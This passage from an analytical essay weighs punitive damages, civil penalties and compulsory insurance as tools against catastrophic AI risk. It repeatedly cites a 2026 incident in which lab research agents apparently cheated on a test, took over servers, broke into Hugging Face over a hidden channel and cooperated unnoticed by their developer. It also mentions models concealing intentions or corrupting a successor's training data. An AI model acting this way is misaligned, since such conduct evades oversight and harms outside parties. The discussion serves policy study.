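He would apply punitive damages only to risks too large for anyone to insure. In the AXRP interview, he said that liability policies seem to top out at around $10 billion. A court could start with a threshold near that figure and raise it for a company that proved it could buy more insurance. Ordinary compensation would cover smaller harms.

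### Weil's formula

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each claimant's punitive damages:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected cost of the harms for which nobody could collect damages. CP is the claimant's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the lab's conduct. A claimant who suffered a tenth of that harm would therefore start with a tenth of N.

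The last fraction adjusts for elasticity, which measures how much precautions against the small harm also reduce the large one. EP is the elasticity for this claimant's kind of injury, and EA is the average across all compensable injuries. If halving the expected harm from break-ins also halves the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If it cuts that risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2.

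Suppose a lab's agents sometimes break into strangers' computers and sometimes send libellous emails, and the two cause equal compensable harm. Better isolation would prevent break-ins and make a catastrophe much less likely, so break-ins have an elasticity of 1. A filter would stop the emails but do little to prevent a catastrophe, so their elasticity is 0.1. If N is $10 million, the formula assigns about $9.1 million to break-ins and $0.9 million to emails. The lab then has a much stronger reason to pay for isolation than for the filter.

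### Hanson's foom liability

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed something similar in *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson is less worried about this than many people are, and he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger is real and cost little if it isn't. He reasoned that such a disaster requires many things to go wrong together, so there should be many more cases in which only some of them do. For example, an AI system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners' control without being able to do much damage.

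His formula is D = (M + H) × F^N, where D is the total damages and H is the victims' actual harm. Policymakers would choose M and F, with M above zero and F above one. N, which is unrelated to Weil's N, is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm: the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had owners who monitored it negligently, underwent a great change in its values, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property. Liability would be strict, and labs would have to carry insurance.

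This formula is attractive because a jury would count conditions instead of estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But Weil objected on AXRP that many of the conditions are matters of degree, they don't obviously deserve equal weight, and raising F to the power of their number is arbitrary. He thinks juries would have almost as much discretion as under his own formula, which is at least meant to measure the right quantity.

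The Hugging Face break-in supports Weil's objection. The attackers were clearly agents, and they took credentials and private code, so at least two conditions seem to apply. Lawyers could argue about four more: whether the research model had a wide range of tasks, whether the hidden message channel was deception, whether OpenAI's monitoring was negligent, and whether taking over a server counts as fighting for control. Hugging Face has no published figure for what it spent on its response. If it spent $2 million, and M were $1 million and F were 10, OpenAI would owe $300 million under two conditions and $3 trillion under six. If F were 2, the range would be a far more manageable $12 million to $192 million, but the same four conditions would still be in dispute.

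### How large would the awards be?

The punitive damages Weil proposes depend heavily on how often near-misses happen. Suppose each run of a research project has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is $10 million per run. If near-misses occur once in a thousand runs, the damages for each one have to cover the expected loss from a thousand runs, or $10 billion. If the near-miss did $2 million of actual harm, the punitive damages would be 5,000 times the compensation.

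| How often a run causes a near-miss | Punitive damages for each near-miss | Ratio to $2 million of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 runs | $10 billion | 5,000 to 1 |
| Once in 100 runs | $1 billion | 500 to 1 |
| Once in 10 runs | $100 million | 50 to 1 |
| Every run | $10 million | 5 to 1 |

Weil's formula produces the $10 billion award if CT means the harm the lab should have expected beforehand, which is $2,000 a run. The claimant's $2 million injury is a thousand times that, so the award is a thousand times the $10 million that the risk costs everyone else. But Weil also writes that estimating CT is mostly a matter of working out how much compensable harm the system actually did. On that reading, CT is $2 million and the award is only $10 million. The lab would then expect to pay $10,000 a run for a $10 million risk. His clinical trial example has the same weakness, because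 a $2 billion award matches the risk only if the company was certain to have an accident of that kind.

The larger awards bring back the judgment-proof problem. In the earlier example, a lab worth $500 billion could have cut a project's expected harm from $15 billion to $10 billion by spending $1 billion on isolation. Suppose isolation makes a catastrophe less likely but leaves near-misses as common as before. If one project in ten has a near-miss, the right award is $150 billion without isolation and $100 billion with it. The lab could pay either award, so it would buy the isolation, which saves it an average of $5 billion in damages per project. If only one project in a hundred has a near-miss, the right awards are $1.5 trillion and $1 trillion. Either would take the lab's entire $500 billion, so the prospect of punitive damages gives it no reason to pay for isolation.

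So Weil's approach works only where near-misses are fairly common. This lab could pay the full award only if at least 3% of projects like this one produced a near-miss.

### Would American courts allow such awards?

Under current law, a claimant usually has to prove malice or recklessness before a jury can award punitive damages. Weil thinks state courts can drop that requirement, although he doesn't expect them to. California's courts can't, because section 3294 of the state's Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. A company generally owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrongdoing, approved it or knowingly allowed it. The on-call staff at OpenAI who advised in June that a test could continue were probably not senior enough to count.

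California's legislature could amend the statute, but the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution would still forbid grossly excessive punishment. The leading case is *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). State Farm had refused to settle claims against Curtis Campbell, a driver it insured, assured him that his assets were safe, and lost at trial. Utah's courts eventually awarded Campbell and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court held that the punitive award was excessive and said few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional.

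Utah's Supreme Court had defended the award with an argument similar to Weil's. It relied on testimony that the insurer was so secretive that it would be punished in at most one case in 50,000, which suggests that damages in that one case should be high. The US Supreme Court answered that this had no bearing on whether the award was reasonable or proportionate to the Campbells' harm. Economists such as Steven Shavell have long wanted punitive damages to make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes liability, but Weil acknowledged on AXRP that courts have not adopted the idea.

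The Court allowed for exceptions to the single-digit limit, saying that a higher ratio may be acceptable where "a particularly egregious act has resulted in only a small amount of economic damages." In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), an oil company brought a baseless lawsuit over drilling rights to push the other side into accepting lower royalties. The actual damages were $19,000 in legal costs, and the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages, a ratio of more than 500 to 1. Three justices gave weight to the millions of dollars potentially at stake. Their opinion also quoted a state court's example, in which a jury could make a man pay thousands of dollars for firing into a crowd even though, by luck, he broke only a $10 pair of glasses.

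That gunman had a near-miss in exactly Weil's sense. But he knew he was shooting at people, and the oil company knew its claim was worthless. A lab that thought its sandbox was secure is less blameworthy. The Court in *State Farm* also considered whether the harm was physical or economic, and whether it came from deliberate wrongdoing or an accident. Hugging Face's loss was economic, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended it.

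*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) poses a more basic problem for Weil. The widow of an Oregon smoker had won about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think about other smokers. The Supreme Court held that a jury may consider harm to other people when deciding how badly the defendant behaved, but may not punish the defendant directly for harming them. It added that "potential harm" in its earlier cases meant harm the defendant might have done to the claimant.

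Nearly all of the harm in Weil's calculation would fall on people other than the claimant. If a $10 trillion loss fell equally on eight billion people, the claimant's share would be $1,250, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing that amount is an expected loss of about a tenth of a cent. Weil suggests that a statute announcing the new damages in advance would help, because the Due Process Clause is partly about fair notice. A statute would provide that notice, but it would not resolve the Court's other objection in *Williams*, that a defendant has no fair chance to contest the claims of people who are not in the case.

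The courts could accept a smaller version of the idea. Agents with full control of one of Hugging Face's machines might have destroyed models that its customers had stored there, and a jury could probably consider that danger to Hugging Face itself when setting punitive damages. But Hugging Face would first have to win a claim for its actual loss, and under present law the economic-loss rule would probably bar that claim in negligence. If a new statute gave it a claim for $2 million, and a court allowed nine times that amount in punitive damages, OpenAI would owe another $18 million. That is far less than the $1 billion or $10 billion that Weil's method could require.

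### Would there be enough near-misses?

Even if constitutional limits on punitive damages were looser, the threat of them would do little to deter a lab that expected no near-misses before a catastrophe. Weil accepts this, but replies that near-misses don't have to be frequent, or even happen, as long as labs expect that they probably would. If the rule works perfectly, labs will be so careful to avoid punitive damages that no court ever awards them. He thinks near-misses are likely because a dangerous system may be short-sighted, or may attempt something ambitious before it is capable enough to succeed. On the podcast AXRP, he gave the example of a system that scams people online to gather resources and takes over its own server before somebody shuts it down.

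The incidents of 2026 are good evidence for Weil on this point. Agents from two labs broke into several outside organisations within a few months, and most of the agents' work was clumsy enough that people could reconstruct it. But these incidents show only that near-misses are common for agents that hack. A model capable of hiding its intentions might behave well until it could do serious damage, so its owners would see no small incidents first.

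The other dangers of automated research produce fewer usable near-misses. If engineers find that one model has passed a flaw to the next and fix it before release, no outsider has a claim. The same is true if guards catch a thief leaving with a copy of the weights. Faster progress has no near-misses at all, and Weil doesn't think tort law can deal with it. In his example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese labs learn from it, and OpenAI responds to the competition by rushing out a system that hurts someone. He says it would not be plausible to hold Meta liable for that.

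### Would labs just prevent the small accidents?

A lab might stop its small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one, for instance by training its agents to avoid companies likely to notice them. Weil designed his formula so that a lab would gain nothing by doing this. Suppose near-misses fall from one in a thousand runs to one in ten thousand, while the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe stays at one in a million. The award for each near-miss should then rise from $10 billion to $100 billion, so the lab still expects to pay $10 million a run.

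The defence fails if the lab prevents nearly all near-misses. If one occurs in every 100,000 runs, the award would have to be $1 trillion, and a lab worth $500 billion would expect to pay only $5 million a run instead of $10 million. If the lab prevents every near-miss, it pays nothing, though the chance of catastrophe hasn't changed. Weil acknowledges that exception. The jury would also have to know how often near-misses occur, and the evidence for that is mostly in the lab's logs.

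Labs could also pay victims to settle quietly. Weil originally considered diverting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, and Hanson later suggested giving much of the money to a more diffuse group than the victims. Either approach would avoid paying $10 billion to someone who lost $2 million, and would discourage people from leaving an unlocked server online in the hope that a rich lab's agent will break in. But a claimant who would keep only a tenth of a $10 billion award would be better off accepting $2 billion in a private settlement, which would save the lab $8 billion. A legislature could require courts to approve these settlements, but it would be hard to catch a lab and a victim who settled before anyone sued.

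### Can a jury put a price on a catastrophe?

To estimate N, Weil would have experts list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe and estimate, for each one, the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. If there is a 1% chance that a model could disable a power grid, and a one-in-10,000 chance that a model with that ability would use it, the overall chance is one in a million. Adding up the expected harms gives a minimum figure, since the experts will have missed some possibilities. The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the lab acted, without assuming that the system was bound to fail, or bound to fail harmlessly.

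In almost every American state, damages for a death leave out the value of the life to the person who died. Weil pointed out on AXRP that if everyone died quickly and painlessly, a strict application of this rule would put damages at zero, because no relatives would be left to claim for their own losses. He doubts that a court that had accepted the rest of his argument would apply the rule so strictly, but he would like legislatures to fix it.

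In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects courts to improvise their estimates of the risk, with widely varying results, and doubts that they would use all the available information. Trout also argues that injuries which reliably indicate a larger danger may be hard to find, and that labs would learn very little from punitive damages about which risks to reduce. A lab might decide that lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. If it faces a $10 billion award, a legal team that cuts its chance of losing by five percentage points is worth $500 million. Trout would instead charge developers a fee for every large training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk, which would not depend on a near-miss happening first.

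Weil replies that any policy on AI risk, including a decision to do nothing, depends on some estimate of how large the risk is. Weil also argues that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make that estimate, because the jury sees a particular system after that system has failed in a particular way.

The second reply is good, but the first proves less than Weil needs. A regulator can require a $1 million precaution whether the expected harm it prevents is $10 million or $10 billion, and a jury in an ordinary negligence case can do the same. Under Weil's formula, the award would be a thousand times larger for the second figure. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's expert might stress that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test, and put the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at one in a billion. Hugging Face's expert might stress that hundreds of agents had worked together without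 OpenAI noticing, and put it at one in a million. No experiment could settle which estimate is right, but if one test in a hundred leads to a near-miss, the first would support an award of $1 million and the second an award of $1 billion.

Weil accepts rough estimates as long as juries are right on average. Being right on average isn't enough when awards approach the value of the company. Suppose the correct award is $200 billion, but four juries in five award nothing and the fifth awards $1 trillion. The average award is correct, but a lab worth $500 billion can pay only half of the $1 trillion, so it expects to pay $100 billion.

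### Extra damages for failing to investigate

A legislature could instead base extra damages on what the lab did, which is much easier to prove than the probability of a catastrophe. A developer that wrongfully caused harm would owe more if it had failed to investigate the danger, disclose it, or hire independent evaluators. This rule would reduce the incentive Ramakrishnan describes to avoid testing. But he thinks no change to the liability rules could adequately solve that problem, so he also wants regulation.

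The extra damages have to exceed what a lab saves by not testing. Suppose an accident would cause $100 million of harm. If the lab had tested its agents, found the danger and carried on, the victims would have a 90% chance of winning, so the lab would expect to pay $90 million. If it never ran the tests, they would have a 40% chance, and it would expect to pay $40 million. An additional award for failing to test would have to exceed $125 million to make testing cheaper, because the victims would have only a 40% chance of collecting it. If they could collect three times their loss, as they can in American antitrust cases, the untested lab would expect to pay $120 million.

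The extra $200 million is only twice the actual harm, so it is very unlikely to violate the Due Process Clause. It also punishes the lab for how it treated these victims rather than for what might have happened to everyone else.

Failure to investigate is harder to define, because a lab can always run one more test. Hiring an independent evaluator is easier to verify, but a lab could choose a friendly one or give it too little time. A court would have to ask what the lab let the evaluator see and whether the lab acted on the results.

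In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could reasonably answer that its staff did investigate the alerts in June and July. Hugging Face could reply that nobody outside the company seems to have checked the test environment before the tests resumed on 7 July. If Hugging Face won, it might recover $6 million instead of $2 million. The larger benefit would be prevention. A company that expected to pay triple for skipping an outside review might have ordered one on 6 July, and the reviewer might well have objected to giving hacking agents access to any server with an internet connection.

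But like Weil's, these damages are available only when an outsider has suffered a loss and can win a lawsuit over it.

### Near-misses that stay inside the lab

A court can't award damages, punitive or otherwise, for an incident that hurt nobody outside the lab. When OpenAI's agents took over the company's own package server on 5 July, only OpenAI suffered a loss. A legislature would have to rely on civil penalties, which, like those in SB 53, don't require a victim.

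Other dangerous industries already have penalties for near-misses. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through nearly all of the thick steel in one part of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The lining held and nobody was hurt. In 2005, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a $5.45 million fine, and the operator paid it.

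A penalty can avoid some of the problems with Weil's damages. The government acts for the whole public, so the objection in *Williams* about absent victims doesn't arise in the same way. The lab also pays while it still has money. A penalty of more than $0.5 billion would change the $500 billion lab's decision to skip the isolation if the lab were certain to pay. If the government caught only one violation in four, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion.

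The Constitution's Excessive Fines Clause also forbids penalties that are grossly disproportionate to the offence. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man tried to leave the country without declaring $357,144 in cash, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The Supreme Court held that this would be excessive, mainly because the money was lawfully his and his only crime was failing to report it. A lab that had merely filed a report late could make a similar argument against a billion-dollar penalty, but the argument would be weaker if the lab had kept running an experiment it knew was dangerous. Courts also give some weight to a legislature's view of how serious an offence is.

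A fine for every near-miss would be a mistake, because it would punish labs for having good monitors. Anthropic's monitor blocked more than 20,000 agent decisions in August. If each drew a $1 million fine, the company would owe over $20 billion for the month, and its cheapest response would be to turn the monitor off. American aviation regulators avoid this problem by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA. An AI statute could likewise waive the fine for a lab that reported a serious near-miss within a few days, and reserve heavy penalties for labs that concealed one or carried on without finding the cause.

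Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the server takeover in early July, but might not have had to pay anything for it. It would have faced a penalty if it restarted the tests two days later without an adequate investigation, whether or not the agents then attacked anyone. The government would not have needed to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and Hugging Face would not have needed to prove a loss. Someone would still have had to decide what counted as an adequate investigation, and would have needed enough access to OpenAI's systems to check whether one had taken place.

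## Would compulsory insurance cover research inside labs?

An insurer that had to pay for a lab's accidents would have a reason to check whether the lab investigates its near-misses properly. Some proposals would therefore make labs buy liability insurance, which pays the damages that a policyholder owes to other people. Massachusetts made car owners buy it in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Compulsory insurance helps ensure that victims get paid, and supporters of requiring it for AI labs hope it would also make research safer.

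### How an insurer could change what a lab does

Insurance can make people less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. One way insurers limit it is to charge riskier customers more. Suppose an insurer charges a lab $12 million a year if the lab's research agents can reach a server with an internet connection, but $7 million if the lab disconnects the server. If working without the connection costs the lab $3 million a year in lost time, disconnecting saves it $2 million a year.

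The insurer could also send an engineer to check that the server is offline. It could refuse to cover the lab unless the lab logged everything its agents did, or exclude damage caused by agents whose safeguards the lab had switched off. With a deductible, the lab would pay, say, the first $10 million of any claim.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts. The volunteers were already safer than other drivers, and they became 30% safer. But Trout adds that few studies are strong enough to show whether buying insurance usually makes people more careful.

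### A policy pays only what the lab owes

A liability insurance policy has the same gaps as liability law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a report about frontier AI, states, "Insurance likely will not work without liability."

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for $2 million in response costs and lost under the economic-loss rule, OpenAI's insurer would typically pay OpenAI's lawyers and nothing to Hugging Face. Hugging Face might have its own cyber policy that paid those costs. That insurer could then sue OpenAI in Hugging Face's place, but the same rule would apply.

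Liability insurance also would not cover faster AI progress or the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own package server, since neither gives an outsider a claim. An insurer that expects no claims from a danger has no financial reason to inspect for it.

In California, compulsory insurance also could not cover the punitive damages Weil proposes for near-misses. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999) that public policy forbids insurers to pay punitive damages on a policyholder's behalf. Unless the legislature changed that rule, the lab would have to pay them itself.

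Insurers have done more to prevent harm where the law made payment nearly certain. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of workers' compensation, which American states introduced in the 1910s to make employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery explains part of the fall, but insurers would have had much less reason to send them if injured workers had usually lost in court.

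### When would the duty to insure begin?

The most important choice in designing a mandate is whether a lab must be insured from the start of training or only from release. Weil proposes compulsory insurance for both training and deploying advanced AI systems. A mandate that applied only from release would not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

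"Deployment" would also have to include internal use. The agents that set up a relay program on Hugging Face's site in May were doing research, and no customer was using them. If a statute covered only training runs and public releases, a lab could use a trained model as a researcher for years without insurance.

| What happens | Cover required only for released models | Cover required for training and internal use too |
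|---|---|---|
| A research agent breaks into another company | No cover for an unreleased model | Pays if the lab is liable, which it may not be for purely financial loss |
| Thieves steal unreleased weights and attack a hospital | No cover | Pays if the lab is liable for guarding them carelessly |
| A flaw passes to a released model and injures a patient | The released model's policy pays | The same policy probably pays, years after the mistake |
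| Research speeds up AI progress | No cover | No cover, because nobody can sue |

Requiring insurance before training begins also gives the insurer more influence, because it can refuse cover until the lab improves its security. If cover starts only after release, the insurer can raise the premium, but by then the research is over.

Even a mandate that starts at training may not give the insurer a reason to look for inherited flaws. Suppose a model corrupts its successor's training data in 2026, and the successor's faulty code injures a hospital patient in 2031. Many policies are "claims-made", which means they pay only for claims that arrive while the policy is in force, and the 2026 policy would have expired. An "occurrence" policy covers later claims about incidents that happened during its term, but the incident that counts is usually the injury, not the mistake that caused it. The 2031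 insurer would therefore pay, so the 2026 insurer would have had no reason to check the training data.

A legislature could require policies that pay for mistakes made during the policy period, no matter when the injury occurs. Insurers would reasonably dislike such policies. Trout describes how workers' exposure to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s led to very costly lawsuits decades later. By then, raising premiums could not change what anyone had done.

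### How America insures nuclear power

In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because they could not get affordable insurance against a major accident. Congress responded with the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. At first, private insurers provided $60 million of cover and the government promised another $500 million. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry.

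The Act now provides two layers of cover for large reactors. The operator must buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator of a large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, the second layer comes to roughly $15 billion, which brings the total to around $16 billion. The operator's liability stops there, and Congress would decide how to help any victims who were still unpaid. In 2024, Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

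If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares a severe accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator loses most of its defences and victims do not have to prove carelessness. The commission made no such declaration after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but insurers still paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

In many countries the operator's liability is exclusive, meaning that victims can sue only the operator. In the United States, they can also sue a company that supplied a faulty part, but the operator's cover pays the damages whoever is liable.

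Private insurers jointly provide the first layer through American Nuclear Insurers (ANI). According to Trout, ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and gives each site a rating that can add a surcharge to its premium. The ratings correlate with the government's safety reports. The industry also has a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, that covers some of the operators' other risks. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body. When one company did not heed the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and to the government, which led to the removal of two senior executives.

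The insurers seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government-commissioned study at the time had estimated once in every 20,000 years. Later accident data were closer to the insurers' figure, though there were too few serious accidents to measure the true rate precisely.

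It's harder to say how much safer the insurers made the plants. Serious incidents fell by more than 90%, but government inspectors were in the plants too and may account for some of the drop. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, corrosion of the reactor lid grew for years despite insurance and inspections.

For AI research, the most useful feature of the Act may be that an operator needs cover to run a reactor, whether or not it has sold any electricity. The Act even covers dangerous research that has no customers, since it applies to university research reactors, for which the government promises up to $500 million above the first $250,000 of liability.

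### Trout's case for copying it

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for frontier models. Their developers would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for events that "cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses", and would have to insure against that liability. The phrase "easily could have" covers some near-misses. For example, if AI agents nearly shut down a power grid and damaged one company's equipment in the process, the company could recover its loss without proving carelessness. Someone would have to decide which events qualified, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactors.

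Trout's main argument for compulsory insurance is that the lab most willing to press ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. A premium turns a distant and uncertain cost into a bill the lab must pay this year. Trout also expects insurers to pool their money, as they did for nuclear power, because no single insurer would want the whole risk. A pool with no competitors could fund safety research, since no rival insurer would benefit for free.

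Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could raise the cost of insuring against injury enough to harm the people it is meant to protect. That matters most for customers, who may pay the extra cost in higher prices. It matters less for a stranger whose computer a research agent has damaged, because the stranger pays the lab nothing.

The cap is a bigger difficulty. Trout wants it to be well above what the developer could pay, but doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make labs more careful. In 2024, none of the independent AI labs was worth that much. In the earlier example, isolation costing $1 billion cut the chance of a catastrophe from 0.3% to 0.2% and, under strict liability, saved a $500 billion lab $500 million in expected damages. A $200 billion cap would reduce that saving to $200 million. Copying the nuclear industry's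 $16 billion cap under Price–Anderson would reduce it to $16 million and make this lab less careful than it is now.

#### When does insurance reduce risk?

According to Trout's 2025 article, insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it only if two conditions hold. First, policyholders must have been taking too little care to begin with, for reasons that don't affect the insurer in the same way, such as a race with competitors. Second, the insurer must have the means and the motive to make them more careful.

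Trout finds the most room for improvement in catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers. Customers can punish a company for an unsafe product by buying elsewhere, but strangers can't. Accidents in internal research are of this kind, so Trout's argument is stronger for research than for chatbots.

Insurers try hardest to prevent accidents when the policy is large, they specialise in one industry and they have few competitors. Mutual insurers have the best record of prevention. Clear, strict liability also helps, because it leaves less to argue about in court and so makes preventing accidents a better investment than hiring lawyers. Under a negligence rule, a single insurer for the whole industry might prefer low safety standards, since juries judge a company partly by what similar companies do.

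Trout therefore opposes a broad mandate under which many AI companies would buy perhaps $100 million of cover with many exclusions. Trout instead recommends a mandate that applies only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer rated highly for financial strength. A lab could not use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would not be independent enough to stand up to the lab. The government would encourage labs to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make insurers set up a joint pool if the labs didn't.

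A $2 billion policy would still give the insurer only a limited interest in safety. If the lab in the earlier example spent $1 billion on the isolation, the insurer's expected payment would fall only from $6 million to $4 million, so no insurer would insist on it. An insurer might well insist that the lab keep hacking agents away from a server with an internet connection, because that costs far less. Trout accepts that insurers would do little about the largest companies' inability to pay for a catastrophe, and relies instead on inspections, shared research and attention to neglected risks.

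Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but finished the research before joining and received no money from the company for it. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, compares AI insurance with the fire insurance that rewarded safer building in eighteenth-century Philadelphia. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, so all three have a commercial interest in the idea.

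### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is a less encouraging precedent. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand the market. Officials hoped insurers would find out which precautions worked and offer discounts to companies that took them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but did little to make insured companies' computers safer.

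Most insurers relied on questionnaires instead of thorough technical inspections. A company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers couldn't tell how safe a customer was, so most based premiums on revenue and industry. A company that improved its security therefore usually paid the same as before.

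Insurers also lacked data, because companies kept many cyberattacks secret. In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until it pays) surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They also didn't always learn from the claims they paid. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards a company had, in case a claimant used the information in court.

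Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and largely agree on requiring certain precautions, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout adds that the business is profitable. In 2017, despite two enormous cyberattacks, insurers paid out only 32.4% of what they collected in premiums.

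The profits don't rebut the criticism, because Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can stay solvent with crude prices. The spread of multi-factor authentication is better evidence for Trout's view, but multi-factor authentication is a simple, well-understood precaution. Nobody has an equally simple way to stop hundreds of agents from co-operating without their developer's knowledge.

Trout's fallback argument is that even a crude premium rises with a company's activity and so discourages excessive activity. But revenue would be a poor measure of internal research, because a lab may earn nothing from the model it uses most. An insurer could instead charge by computing power or by the number of agents at work. A lab would then pay more for doing more research but get no discount for doing it carefully.

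In Trout's favour, the mandate would cover only a handful of labs, whereas cyber insurers have many thousands of customers and can't send engineers to them all. If a lab paid $200 million a year for its policy, the insurer could keep 20 engineers there, at $1 million each, for a tenth of the premium.

### The market in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have mostly been moving away from covering AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from business policies, and that state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. Many existing policies still cover AI by default because insurers wrote them before the technology spread, but the exclusions could take effect as companies renew.

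OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, which is 0.06% of the value of a $500 billion lab. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times that amount, to settle a single copyright case. This was the largest copyright settlement in history, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). CSIS reports that Anthropic is paying it from its own funds.

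A few specialist insurers are moving the other way. In June 2026, CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has tested, and AIUC, Armilla AI and Testudo offer other AI cover. But a customer can get at most about $25 million to $50 million of cover from this market, and the products are mainly for businesses that sell or use AI, not for labs experimenting with unreleased models.

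The policies labs already hold don't fit an escaped research agent well either. General liability insurance covers injuries and damage to physical property, but Hugging Face suffered neither. Professional liability insurance for technology companies usually covers mistakes in work for customers. Trout says some cyber policies might pay if a company's AI agent worsened a data breach, but this would be unusual. Existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure.

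No insurer appears to have announced new prices or terms in response to the summer's break-ins. OpenAI's report on the break-ins would be useful to insurers because it gives the dates of the early warnings, the number of servers involved and the flaw the agents used. It does not give the cost to Hugging Face.

### How would an insurer price automated research?

An insurer would have almost no past claims to work from, so it would have to estimate each step that leads to a claim. Suppose a lab runs 100 hacking tests a year, its AI agents escape in one test out of 50, and the average outsider they harm loses $20 million. If the lab owes that money after one escape in ten, the insurer should expect to pay $4 million a year. Better isolation that halved the escapes would save the insurer $2 million a year, so it could offer the lab a discount.

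The price of insurance depends as much on the law as on how dangerous the research is. If Congress passed the AI Agent Accountability Act, the lab might owe damages after half of all escapes instead of a tenth. The expected payment would rise to $20 million, even though the research would be no more dangerous. Halving the escapes would then save the insurer $10 million, so it could offer a much larger discount for isolation.

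An insurer could obtain some of these numbers by testing. Trout points out that experts can attack a live AI system cheaply to see how it fails, which nobody can do with a nuclear reactor. The insurer would also need the lab's logs of what its agents did, its records of past escapes, and access to the computers the agents ran on. Summary figures would not be enough. For example, Anthropic's monitor blocked more than 20,000 agent decisions in August, but an insurer couldn't use that figure to set a premium without knowing which of the decisions were dangerous and what the monitor had missed.

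Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that labs would resist giving outsiders this access. If the insurer were a mutual, a lab's competitors would own part of it. Trout suggests that labs could lend the mutual engineers, as nuclear companies have done in similar programmes, but a lab might not want a rival's engineer reading its training code. The mutual would probably need its own permanent staff and strict rules on what they could tell its owners.

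An inspector's warnings could also become evidence in a lawsuit, so the insurer would share the lab's interest in not writing them down. A law requiring labs to report serious incidents would reduce the problem, because an insurer could no longer save money by keeping those incidents quiet. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents because insurers need the figures to set prices.

A lab's research can also change significantly during the term of an annual policy. The lab might double the number of its agents in March and give them new permissions in June. It would need to tell the insurer about these changes as they happened, and the insurer would need the right to suspend cover until it had checked them. If the law required the lab to have cover to run its agents, a suspension would stop the research, and the insurer would have more power over that research than most regulators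 do now.

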